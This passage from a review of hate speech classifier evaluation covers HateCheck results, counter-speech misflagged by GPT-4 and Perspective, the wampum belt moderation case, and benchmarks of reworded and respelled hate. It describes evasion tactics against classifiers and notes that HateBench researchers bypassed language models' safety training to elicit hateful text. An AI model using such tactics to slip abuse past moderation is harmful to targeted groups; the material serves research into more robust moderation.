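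But the extra training significantly lowered macro F1 on ordinary tweets, which had been about 70 for one dataset and 72 for the other. One harmless tweet asking for a scholarship had a space after every letter. The model gave the correct label a probability of 98% before the extra training and 1% afterwards. Every respelled sentence in HateCheck is hateful, so the model had apparently learned to treat the spacing itself as a sign of hate.

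Quotation carries a similar risk, because HateCheck has no test in which somebody quotes abuse approvingly. These gaps do limited damage in a test suite, but a training set also needs harmless respellings and hateful quotations. The extra training did have some wider benefits. For example, it raised the probability of the correct label from 21% to 98% for a hateful tweet about men, a group that HateCheck leaves out.

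Other training data can also improve results on HateCheck without including any of its test cases. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) report in *To Jev or Not?* that DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached a macro F1 of 84.5 on HateCheck after training on sentences that people had written to fool a classifier. It scored 27.3 and 33.4 after training on two collections of social media posts.

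### Ten more languages and a test that changes

HateCheck is in English, so its results might reflect English datasets or grammar. *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native speakers with experience in hate speech research adapted the English sentences, changing idioms and slurs where a literal translation would have sounded wrong. The resulting suite has 36,582 sentences.

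They tested XLM-T, a transformer trained on tweets in more than 30 languages. They fine-tuned it on hate speech datasets in three languages, and its macro F1 on held-out data was 84.7 for Spanish, 76.3 for Italian and 73.3 for Portuguese.

XLM-T's accuracy on negated hate ranged from 10% in Hindi to 44% in Mandarin. In French, it flagged 72.1% of both the hateful negations and the harmless negated hate, and in Polish it flagged 65.0% of both. Mandarin was the only language where the gap exceeded ten points, with 72% of the hateful sentences flagged and 56% of the harmless ones. The model did no better in the three languages with training data than in the others, so training on data in the right language didn't help it handle denials.

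XLM-T's accuracy on counter-speech varied more, from about 10% in Arabic to more than 60% on one of the two tests in Polish and in Spanish. It handled respelling better, catching 58% to 95% of respelled hate, depending on the language and the type of change. Some of the changes were specific to Arabic and Chinese script.

*AAA* (Calabrese et al., 2021), short for Adversarial Attacks against Abuse, generates test cases by altering posts from a developer's own training and test data, whereas HateCheck uses a fixed list of sentences. AAA can therefore target the particular words a classifier relies on, which a general list may miss. However, developers with different datasets face different tests, so their AAA scores are harder to compare than HateCheck scores.

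### Instructed language models in 2025 and 2026

The first instructed models improved on negation much more than on counter-speech. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL, with different definitions of hate speech in the prompt. Averaged over the prompts, Llama 3 classified 63% of the negated hate correctly and Flan-T5 78%, far above the 4% to 13% of Perspective and the BERT models. On counter-speech that quotes hate, however, the three models were wrong 77% to 94% of the time, and Llama 3 did worst even though it was the best of the three overall.

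Rewording the prompt reduced some errors but increased others. A definition that excluded attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions lowered Mistral's error rate on misleading harmless sentences from 35% to 23%, but the model then missed more hate with altered spelling.

The strongest models of 2026 do far better. Paschalides and colleagues report a macro F1 of 97.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 97.6 for GPT-6 Sol. A score of 97.6 corresponds to about 77 mistakes in the whole suite. Even if all of them were among the 447 sentences of negated hate and counter-speech, GPT-6 Sol would have labelled 83% of those sentences correctly, compared with 13% for Perspective.

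The prompt helped somewhat by telling the models to judge counter-speech and negated hate by meaning rather than by hateful words. But models also do well without this hint. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four models from Chinese companies only whether each text was hateful. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. Each model must therefore have labelled at least 90% of the harmless sentences correctly, compared with 48% for Perspective.

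Some of the old failures remain in weaker forms:

- **Counter-speech.** MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the four models, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it. Perspective had flagged 146. In its explanations, MiniMax recognized the quotation but objected to the quoted words anyway.
- **Women as targets.** Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. They tended to explain the hostility as personal dislike. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, made no statistically significant difference.
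- **Reclaimed slurs.** Perspective was right on only 28% of HateCheck's sentences in which members of a group use a slur for themselves. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 still flags such uses of two slurs at high rates.

All four of Wang and Song's models got the same 26 sentences wrong. Twenty-four of these are abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels them harmless because its definition of hate requires a protected group. The models' errors on these sentences come from a broader definition of hate rather than from misreading the language.

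Performance is also lower outside English. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) contains similar tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Among models without extra training, OpenAI's o3 had the best F1 scores in all four languages, from 80 in Thai to 89 in Indonesian. These models scored lowest on the two counter-speech tests and also did poorly on negated hate. After fine-tuning on local hate speech data, the open model Gemma scored slightly higher than o3 in Thai and Vietnamese. Fine-tuning also narrowed some of the gaps between tests but did not close them.

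Cost may keep the best models out of everyday moderation. In tests by Paschalides and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol cost $1.18 per 1,000 sentences. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, and at that volume GPT-6 Sol would cost about $590,000 a day. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, cost about $0.03 per 1,000 sentences and had a macro F1 of 96.0. Small open models are cheap to run but weaker. Qwen3.5-4B scored 78.2, and the 2B version scored 48.3, worse than the BERT models of 2020.

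### How far a good score can be trusted

A low score on a functional test reveals a weakness, but a classifier with a high score may still show that weakness on other sentences. Röttger and colleagues make this point and recommend using HateCheck alongside tests on real posts. Recent language models may also have seen HateCheck's sentences and labels during training, because both have been online for years. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 did, since it did best on HateCheck with no definition in the prompt. Paschalides and colleagues could not rule out such exposure for their models.

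The sentences are also much simpler than most posts. They average about nine words, have one clear meaning, and come without a conversation, a picture or any information about the speaker. Few combine several difficulties, for example by quoting respelled abuse and then denying it.

Results on real posts suggest that the simplicity of HateCheck's tests raises scores. GPT-6 Sol's macro F1 was 97.6 on HateCheck but 77.6 on HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab, and 68.2 on a set of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Part of the gap arises because annotators disagree more about real posts and each dataset defines hate differently. Even so, a platform choosing a classifier would be unwise to expect a score near 97.6 on its own posts.

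HateCheck's sentences are also fixed, so they don't reflect later changes in language. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on such changes. One experiment scored the models separately on Reddit posts from each year from 2017 to 2022. Most of them appeared to be worse at finding hateful posts from later years. GPT-4o's F1 on the hateful class fell from 76 for 2017 posts to 60 for 2022 posts.

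Much of this decline probably comes from a drop in the share of hateful posts, which lowers precision and therefore F1. The model FLAN-T5-small seems to have labelled every post harmless, and if so, its scores imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%. With its 2017 error rates, GPT-4o would have scored about 64 in 2022, so changes in language can explain only a small part of the fall.

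The comparison of rankings is better evidence, because all the models were tested on the same posts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the models by their HateCheck scores, by their results in the Reddit experiment, and by their results on 341 pairs of sentences in which a newly coined term, such as "doomscrolling", replaced an ordinary one without changing the meaning.

A rank correlation ranges from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical. The correlation between the models' rankings on HateCheck and on the Reddit posts was −0.27 (90% confidence interval −0.59 to 0.13). For the new words it was −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.32). Both intervals include zero, so they give no good evidence that models with high HateCheck scores do worse on changing language. But they make a strong positive relationship unlikely, and a developer would need one to choose a model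 by its HateCheck score. The prompt asked the models whether a text was "toxic" or "respectful", which is a somewhat different question from HateCheck's. The newest model compared was GPT-4o, and the result may not hold for models that now score above 95.

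## Counter-speech that quotes the abuse it opposes

The first instructed language models handled counter-speech worse than negated hate. Recognizing counter-speech depends on telling apart using words and mentioning them, a distinction from the philosophy of language. Someone who writes "[IDENTITY] are born greedy" uses the words to insult a group, while someone who writes "The charge that [IDENTITY] are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" mentions them to reject them. The second sentence contains the whole insult, so a classifier has to work out from the other words that the writer opposes it.

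Formal writing marks someone else's words or claims with quotation marks, italics or a phrase such as "the charge that", but replies on social media often leave these out. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reply that asks, "What do you mean by being forced fed?" The last three words come from a post complaining about Islam in schools, but a classifier given only the reply lacks that context.

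### Replies to hate and misinformation

Gligorić and colleagues gathered 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply to it. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while social media users and people recruited for the task wrote the replies to misinformation. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words, so the replies tend to repeat the language they oppose, although some of these runs may be ordinary phrases. Two annotators checked 160 of the texts and found no mentions among the harmful statements and no uses among the replies.

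The models had two tasks. The first was to decide whether a text used harmful language or mentioned it. The second was the usual moderation task of deciding whether the text was hateful or, in the second half of the study, misinformation. On the first task, GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the replies to hate speech as uses and 4.4% of the hateful statements as mentions. The table gives the results of the moderation task for hate speech, in percent. The RoBERTa model was fine-tuned to detect hate.

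| Classifier | Counter-speech flagged as hate | Hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, identity attack score | 21.1 | 33.3 |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0 | 36.7 |
| RoBERTa | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 20.0 |

These rates are consistent with a test set of about 90 replies, of which GPT-4 wrongly flagged eight and Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 18. The ranking is plausible, but a few different replies could have changed any of the rates by several percentage points.

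GPT-4 flagged replies to hate more often when they contained quotation marks, at 28.6% (two of seven) against 7.2% (six of 83) for those without. These are too few replies to rule out chance (p = 0.056). Replies to misinformation showed the same pattern, with 25% flagged against 9.8%, and that difference was statistically significant. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people use quotation marks to distance themselves from the harshest language when they repeat it word for word. If so, the replies that mark their quotations most clearly also contain the words most likely to trigger a classifier that relies on wording.

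The error rate also varied with the group under attack. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of the replies defending Jewish people, 4.8% of those defending Muslims and 1.2% of those defending women. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed similar differences. It also caught 98% of the hate against Jewish people but only 54% of the hate against migrants, and it almost never flagged replies defending migrants. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have a lower threshold for calling a text hateful when the text mentions certain groups.

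The models made fewer mistakes when replies to misinformation used blunt words such as "fake" and "lying". Wrongly flagged replies more often contained "vaccine", "gene" and "please". A patient correction explaining how a vaccine works was therefore more likely to be flagged as misinformation than an accusation of lying.

### Does the confusion cause the false positives?

To connect the two tasks, Gligorić and colleagues split the replies by whether a model had judged use and mention correctly. Across hate and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the misjudged replies and 4.5% of the others. This gap is consistent with GPT-4 flagging counter-speech because it confuses mention with use.

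But some replies may be harder to judge than others. A reply that repeats a vicious phrase or disagrees only faintly could cause mistakes on both tasks without either mistake causing the other. GPT-4 also mistook about 18 of the 90 replies to hate for uses but flagged only eight, so it must have left at least ten of the misjudged replies unflagged. For hate speech alone, the two rates were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.37).

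It is also unclear how the replies were divided. GPT-4's false positive rate over all the replies was about 10%, and the two groups' rates of 15.8% and 4.5% average to 10% only if about half of the replies were in the misjudged group. But GPT-4 had misjudged only 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. For hate speech, the published statistics imply almost the same group sizes for all three GPT models tested, so the misjudged group may contain every reply that any of the three got wrong. In that case, the comparison is mostly between difficult replies and easy ones.

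### Explaining the distinction in the prompt

Changing the prompt is a better test of cause, because the replies stay the same. Gligorić and colleagues tried three changes:

1. **Examples.** The prompt included five labelled texts, three hateful and two harmless. Each harmless one repeated a hateful example from the same prompt and condemned it.
2. **An instruction.** The prompt explained that a text is not hateful if it only mentions hateful language in order to rebut it.
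3. **Both, with reasoning.** The prompt defined use and mention, gave the instruction and the examples, and told the model to reason step by step. In the worked examples, the first step was to decide whether the hateful language was used or mentioned.

The table shows the effect of each change compared with the original prompt. The first number in each cell is the percentage change in the rate of wrongly flagged replies, and the second is the percentage change in the rate of harmful statements caught.

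| Task and model | Examples | Instruction | Both, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, GPT-4 | −43 / −1 | −39 / −1 | −83 / −3 |
| Hate speech, GPT-3.5 Turbo | −42 / −3 | −42 / −6 | −78 / −4 |
| Misinformation, GPT-4 | −48 / −6 | −28 / −3 | −59 / −3 |
| Misinformation, GPT-3.5 Turbo | −58 / −8 | −47 / −7 | −73 / −27 |

When GPT-4 was used to detect hate speech, the longest prompt lowered the false positive rate from 8.9% to about 1.5%, while the share of hate caught fell from 80% to 77.6%. The 83% reduction in false positives matches a drop from 23 wrongly flagged replies to four, so this test was probably small too, but an effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

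Part of the effect may come from telling the model what to answer. A model would also flag fewer replies if it became more lenient about everything, but it would then miss more harmful statements. GPT-4 missed only slightly more. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed more than a quarter of the misinformation it had caught before, so much of its improvement on that task probably came from leniency.

Prompts have helped less in other studies. *Policy Over Purpose* examined 300 posts containing one of three slurs that members of the target group sometimes reclaim. At least five members of the relevant community labeled each post. One prompt described only the task, and another added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. In the tests by Melis and colleagues, more detailed definitions of hate speech made Llama 3 more likely to flag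 harmless sentences that resemble hate.

The difference may come from what the text itself shows. Experts usually state their disagreement in their replies, and a prompt can tell the model to look for it. Whether a slur is reclaimed often depends on who is speaking, and a definition can't supply that information.

### Newer models and commercial services

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the strongest models of 2026 label most of HateCheck's counter-speech correctly, at least in English. Commercial services have also wrongly flagged counter-speech in text more varied than HateCheck's. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Perspective, in 2024. They read 928 false positives from two datasets and recorded the apparent reason for each, using a method that estimates how much every word contributed to a score. Counter-speech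 made up 6% to 9% of false positives, depending on the service, and neutral descriptions involving a group made up 9% to 35%. These shares depend on how much of each kind of text the datasets contained, so they aren't error rates.

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested AutoMod, the automated moderation tool on the live-streaming site Twitch, by sending more than 107,000 comments through it from accounts created for the study. AutoMod blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to teach or to empower. It also let through up to 94% of the hateful messages in some datasets, but blocked all of them once the researchers added slurs. A filter that depends so heavily on slurs will treat a comment explaining a slur much like one using it as abuse.

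### Giving counter-speech its own label

Most of the remedies so far don't change the model. Ng and colleagues recommend adding carefully chosen counter-speech to the fine-tuning data, but counter-speech is hard to find in a dataset with only two labels, because a reply that condemns abuse has the same non-abusive label as a comment about the weather. A separate label for counter-speech lets developers count a classifier's mistakes on it and add more counter-speech if the data has too little.

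*Thou Shalt Not Hate* (2018) introduced the first dataset labeled for counter-speech, 13,924 YouTube comments that annotators had marked as counter-speech or not. It also reported an F1 of 0.60 for models trained to recognize different types of counter-speech. According to *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), most later datasets kept the yes-or-no label and only three recorded types. Some researchers collected comments that people had posted on their own, and others paid crowd workers or asked experts to write replies.

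*Countering hate on social media* (2020) labels German tweets by the account that posted them, which is faster than reading them one by one. The researchers downloaded the tweets of 2,120 known members of an organized hate group and another 4.3 million tweets from 1,472 accounts that they identified as engaging in counter-speech. They acknowledge that not everything the counter-speech accounts posted was counter-speech. A classifier trained on these labels can also do well by learning which topics and phrases each side prefers, without learning what makes a reply oppose abuse.

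### Replies to abuse of footballers

Chung and Bright (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Robustness for Abuse Mitigation with Counterspeech*, compared real replies with replies written on request. They started with 3.1 million tweets aimed at players in England's Premier League during the 2021–22 season. A classifier flagged likely abuse, and the researchers checked the tweets it flagged, which left 4,556 abusive tweets. They then collected direct replies of at least ten words and had annotators label all 6,955.

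Each reply received three labels, for whether it disagreed with the abuse, whether it supported the player and whether it was itself abusive. Sixty-two percent disagreed with the abuse and 34% agreed. Only 7% expressed support for the player, so most people who objected did so by challenging the abuser. Seven percent of the replies were abusive. Separate labels can show that a reply both opposes abuse and is abusive, which a single counter-speech label would hide.

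Chung and Bright also used adversarial data collection, in which people write examples to fool a model and researchers then train on them. Ten members of an organization that deals with online abuse spent an hour on each of four rounds. They read machine-written abuse against nine groups, such as Native Americans and people with physical disabilities, and tried to write replies that a DistilBERT model would misclassify. Their tactics included emojis, slang, quotations from famous people and replies that repeated a slur to explain why it was wrong. They produced 1,911 pairs of abuse and reply. The model misclassified 47% of replies that used emojis and hashtags, the highest rate for any tactic, and 5% of those that used disguised spelling, the lowest.

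The models in this experiment classified replies by whether they disagreed with the abuse, not by whether they were abusive, so the results are only indirect evidence about false positives. The table gives macro F1. Experts or crowd workers wrote the synthetic replies for earlier datasets, in one case by editing machine-written text.

| Training data | Football replies | Football and synthetic replies | Adversarial replies |
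|---|---|---|---|
| Football replies only | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Football and synthetic | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Football, synthetic and one adversarial round | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Football, synthetic and four adversarial rounds | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Adding synthetic replies to the training data raised the score by six points on the mixed test set but by only one on real football replies. Adding adversarial replies raised the score on other adversarial replies by 19 points but brought no lasting improvement on the football replies. Three more rounds of adversarial replies brought no overall gain over the first. Chung and Bright suggest that the adversarial examples were too few to matter beside the much larger training set, and that the change of target groups may have made learning harder. They didn't train a model on synthetic replies alone, so the experiment doesn't show how well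 such a model would handle real ones.

Even the 19-point gain is less impressive than it looks. Most of the adversarial texts were counter-speech, including more than 90% of those in the second and third rounds. Labelling every text as counter-speech would give macro F1 scores of about 0.37, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.45 on the four rounds. The model trained on football and synthetic replies had exactly these scores, so it had almost certainly stopped distinguishing between the two classes on this material. After adversarial training, the model could distinguish between them in some cases. The test set was also small, with about 190 pairs across the four rounds.

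Differences in style help explain why synthetic replies were of little use on football tweets. Real counter-speech was short, emotional and full of slang, and it often referred to a particular match or player. One reply defended a footballer as "sensational for us 90% of his time here". Experts wrote formally and argued from evidence. Experts also wrote the replies to hate in Gligorić and colleagues' test, so models may well make more mistakes on ordinary users' replies.

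### The removal of the wampum belt post

In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture on Facebook of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells that records a story or an agreement. The belt was about the unmarked graves discovered that year at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. Its title was "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", a phrase from the army officer who founded the first US federal boarding school for Native children. The artist wrote that the work's "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

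Facebook removed the post the next day. In its 2021 *Wampum belt* decision, the Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's moderation decisions on Facebook, describes in detail how this happened.

One classifier analysed the post's content and was not very confident that it broke the rules on hate speech. Another used contextual signals to predict that many people might see the post. Because widely shared hate speech can do more harm, Meta's system sent the post to a human reviewer, although no user had reported it. The reviewer judged it to be hate speech and removed it. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer reached the same conclusion.

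Meta restored the post after the Board took up the case, and acknowledged in *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork* that it had removed the post in error. Meta could not explain why two reviewers had made the same mistake, since its moderators don't record their reasons. Both reviewers were in the Asia-Pacific region and may have known little about residential schools in North America. The post had the usual signs of a mention, since the title was in quotation marks and the artist had stated the purpose of the work. But Meta's internal guidance told moderators to lean toward removal if a post contained hate speech and its intent was unclear. The Board found that the guidance offered little help in telling counter-speech from hate.

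Meta's reviewers marked each post as violating or non-violating, without noting whether a harmless post had quoted hate to condemn it. Meta regularly measured its accuracy on hate speech as a whole, but without that label it would have had to assemble a sample by hand to measure its accuracy on counter-speech. The Board asked Meta to carry out this assessment. It had also requested data on the classifier's performance and threshold, which Meta said it had not had time to prepare, so there is no figure in the decision for how often the classifier made this kind of mistake.

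### When abusers pose as quoting

The Board says that calling a post hate speech when its author is raising awareness of an atrocity is an affront to that person's dignity and may lead to self-censorship. Targets of hate speech are the most likely to suffer this, since they have the most reason to quote it.

A general exemption for quotations would create a different problem, because people can use mentions to hide their real intentions. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that harmful content could spread more easily under their remedy if it took the form of counter-speech. People can also use counter-speech to harass their political opponents. Meta's guidance warned moderators that a clear statement of intent doesn't always change the meaning of a hateful post.

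With the longest prompt, GPT-4 wrongly flagged about seven fewer of every 100 replies to hate, but missed two or three more of every 100 hateful statements. As a rough guide, if both mistakes are equally bad, the prompt does more good than harm as long as hateful statements are no more than about three times as common as such replies. On a site where hateful posts are ten times as common, GPT-4 would miss about 24 more of them for every seven fewer replies it wrongly flagged. A platform might still accept this if wrongly removing a reply did more damage than leaving up one more hateful post among many.

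The real downside could be larger, because none of the hateful statements the annotators checked was a mention. The test can't show how the prompt would handle a post that repeats a slur under the pretence of reporting it. To measure this risk, researchers would need posts that quote abuse approvingly, which HateCheck also lacks, and replies that quote the same abuse to condemn it.

Human reviewers could catch some of these cases if they had more context. The Board had already recommended letting people who appeal a removal indicate that their post falls under an exception, such as condemning hate speech. It also asked Meta to test whether reviewers decide more accurately when they know that someone has contested the first decision. Abusers could claim an exception too, so reviewers would still have to read the whole post.

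## SoftHateBench: hostility reworded as polite argument

People who disguise abuse as a quotation leave the abusive words intact. Other disguises alter the words. Some change characters, as in HateCheck's spelling tests, so that a model like BERT receives fragments instead of a word it has learned. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) explains that a small change in spelling can change the model's numerical representation of a word greatly and unpredictably. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), randomly deleting 15% of the characters in a sample of tweets lowered a RoBERTa model's F1 from 97 to 76.

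Writers also disguise abuse by rewording it. They spell everything correctly but leave out slurs, insults and threats, so the text has no abusive word for a classifier to recognize or a spelling corrector to restore. Earlier studies of evasion, such as Gröndahl and colleagues' *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), showed that simple changes to a text could defeat classifiers that did well on held-out tests.

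### Keeping the position fixed

*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tests classifiers on "soft hate", which presents hostility toward a group as a reasonable argument about safety, values or tradition. It divides such an argument into statements in the text and steps that readers supply. The table adapts one of its examples.

| Part of the argument | In the text? | Example |
|---|---|---|
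| Shared belief | Yes | Groups that raise crime harm a community. |
| Claim about the group | Yes | [IDENTITY] raise crime in our town. |
| Intermediate conclusion | No | [IDENTITY] harm our community. |
| General rule | No | Whatever causes harm needs controlling. |
| Position | No | [IDENTITY] should be expelled. |

Su and colleagues began with 265,959 posts from six existing datasets. They removed harmless posts, near-duplicates and very short texts, then kept the 16,426 posts that at least eight of 11 classifiers flagged. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, identified the position and the target group in each post and wrote a polite argument for that position. Other models scored how well each step of an argument supported the next. Annotators reviewed the highest-scoring arguments for each group, which left 4,745. These cover 28 target groups and seven domains, such as religion, gender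 and nationality.

Each of the 4,745 cases has four versions: the original post, the polite argument, a version that only hints at the targeted group, and an informal post that hides its hostility behind disclaimers. The table gives the percentage that models labelled hateful. Encoder classifiers are fine-tuned transformers such as BERT, and safety models are language models built for moderation.

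| Models | Original post | Polite argument | Group hinted at | Hostility veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder classifiers (3) | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| General language models (6) | 89.8 | 61.0 | 41.3 | 30.1 |
| Safety models (3) | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| All 12 | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |

One encoder classifier caught only a quarter of the original posts and none of the polite arguments. DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 36% of the polite arguments, which it had written itself. The safety model Qwen3Guard was the one exception to the general decline. It caught 28% of the polite arguments but 71% of the versions that only hinted at the group.

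The way Su and colleagues selected the texts exaggerates the drop. Every original post had already been flagged by most of the 11 classifiers, several of which were also among the 12 models tested. The polite arguments had to get past a filter made of two other classifiers. The benchmark therefore compares posts that classifiers catch easily with texts chosen partly because classifiers miss them. GPT-5 mini wasn't used in either selection, and its detection rate was still 21 points lower on the polite arguments, so using tested models to select the texts can't explain the whole drop.

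The main test also contains no harmless texts, so a model could score well by flagging everything. For a smaller test, Su and colleagues generated arguments for welcoming or protecting the same groups and combined them with veiled hostile posts. GPT-5 mini was right on 72.6% of this set, DeepSeek-V3.1 on 62.3% and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS on 55.1%. If the set was half friendly arguments and half veiled posts, which would fit these scores, the three models wrongly flagged only about 5%, 0% and 1% of the friendly arguments, and nearly all their errors were missed hostility. But friendly arguments are an easy test. A model that learned to catch soft hate might start flagging ordinary arguments about immigration or religious dress, and the benchmark can't test for this because it has no such texts.

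Su and colleagues also added the missing intermediate conclusion to the veiled posts, which raised the share that Qwen3-4B caught from 23% to 92%. They conclude that models can recognize the hostility but fail to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it. A simpler explanation is that an added sentence such as "[IDENTITY] harm our community" is openly hostile, so a model could flag it without following any argument.

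### Whether the reworded texts are still abuse

Three annotators checked 500 cases in all three reworded versions. By majority vote, they could infer a hostile position from 85% of the polite arguments, 76% of the versions that hinted at the group and 64% of the veiled posts. The models may therefore have been right not to flag some of the texts they appeared to miss. If every text GPT-5 mini flagged would pass this check, it caught 83% of the polite arguments that would pass and 78% of the veiled posts that would, which is much closer to its 92% on the original posts. On the same assumption, the encoder classifiers still caught only 20% and 11%.

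One published example shows why annotators might disagree. The original post is a remark about burning a Muslim woman's headscarf. The polite version states that public institutions often ban clothing seen as promoting a religious ideology, and that schools and government bodies in secular states have rejected the headscarf. Both of these claims could appear in a news report. The polite version also omits the violence, so it doesn't really express the same position as the original.

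The answer also depends on the definition of hate speech. The United Nations definition covers communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are. The argument about crime plausibly meets this definition because it makes a hostile generalization about a whole group, but the sentences about headscarves probably don't. Su and colleagues prompted the language models with a broader definition that included advocacy of exclusion or the removal of rights.

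Definitions that require a protected group exclude some of the benchmark's targets. GPT-5 mini caught 85% of the polite arguments against gay and lesbian people but only 20% of those against "elites". Su and colleagues suggest that such gaps may reflect uneven safety training or unclear norms. Under HateCheck's definition, though, a model would be correct not to flag hostility toward elites.

The law doesn't settle the matter either. Davidson and colleagues note in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) that the First Amendment protects hate speech in the United States, while people convicted of it elsewhere can face fines or prison. They add that many sites write their own rules. Su and colleagues call their texts "policy-compliant" because they avoid explicit violations such as slurs and threats, so a moderator who left one up might be applying the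 rules correctly. The benchmark therefore measures how much implied hostility models miss, which may be far more than the amount of rule-breaking content a platform would miss.

### Text from newer language models

SoftHateBench used a language model to disguise hostility, whereas *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on model-written text that was not deliberately disguised. The researchers gave six language models simple prompts about 34 groups, sometimes after bypassing the models' safety training. Removing refusals left 7,838 texts, of which annotators labelled 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless. The researchers then tested eight classifiers whose definitions of hate speech were close to the UN's.

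All eight classifiers had lower macro F1 scores on text from GPT-4 than from the older GPT-3.5. Perspective fell from 0.878 to 0.621 and OpenAI's moderation service from 0.905 to 0.658, while TweetHate, a classifier trained on tweets, fell only from 0.840 to 0.824. Shen and colleagues conclude that existing classifiers have trouble identifying hate speech from newer models.

Perspective seems to have a different problem, which is that it flags too many harmless texts. Its accuracy on harmless texts fell from 81.5% for GPT-3.5 to 46.3% for GPT-4. These figures, together with the macro F1 scores and class sizes, imply that it caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and 98% of GPT-4's. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, often just for emphasis, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's.

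Classifiers that depend on offensive words will miss the polite hostility in SoftHateBench and flag the friendly swearing in HateBench. Machine authorship doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, since most of the classifiers did better on the model-written texts than on a comparison set of human posts, where Perspective scored 0.679. A comparison of two models from one company can't establish a trend.

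### Correcting the spelling

Respelling is easier to counter than rewording because a program can restore the original word before the text is classified. An early filter by Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano did this with a list of known insults. Later correctors also use the surrounding words. In *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (2019), deliberate misspellings lowered the average toxicity score of one group of sentences from 0.55 to 0.33. Correction brought the scores back close to their original levels, and occasionally above them because it also fixed misspellings that were already in the comments.

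Artificial misspellings may be easier to correct than the ones people invent. For *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) inserted respellings collected from social media into toxic comments and kept 1,339 that crowd workers judged realistic. Four spelling correctors restored between 58% and 76% of the altered words. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the comments with normal spelling and 67.2% of the respelled ones. A BERT model caught 55.7% of the respelled comments. Perspective had become much better at handling older misspellings. A misspelled insult from Hosseini and colleagues' 2017 study scored 0.20 originally and 0.88 in 2022.

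Correction can also create false positives. Some ordinary words, such as "duck", double as disguised profanity, so a corrector that ignores context could turn a harmless comment into an obscene one. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024), which corrected comments in Portuguese and English before measuring their toxicity, found that its corrector was more likely to replace a misspelled word with an unrelated one when the word was short.

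Tests of text correction rarely measure how often it damages harmless text. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) report that a Polish safety classifier's macro F1 fell from 49.6 on the original text to an average of 40.5 across six kinds of altered text. A program that reversed common alterations raised the average to 47.3, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. But all 520 test prompts were harmful, so the result doesn't show how often the program would damage harmless ones. Górski and colleagues also acknowledge that the program reversed changes they had made themselves, which is easier than countering an opponent who adapts.

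### Reading characters and training on altered text

Another option is a character-level model, which starts from individual characters and learns which groups of them to combine. BERT instead uses a fixed list of word fragments. *Charformer* (2021) reports that character-level models did better than a fragment-based one on two sets of online comments labelled for toxicity.

Lees and colleagues built Jigsaw's later Perspective model on this design and tested it on comments with up to half the characters altered. It did better than the fragment-based models at every level of alteration, although all of them got worse as more characters were altered.

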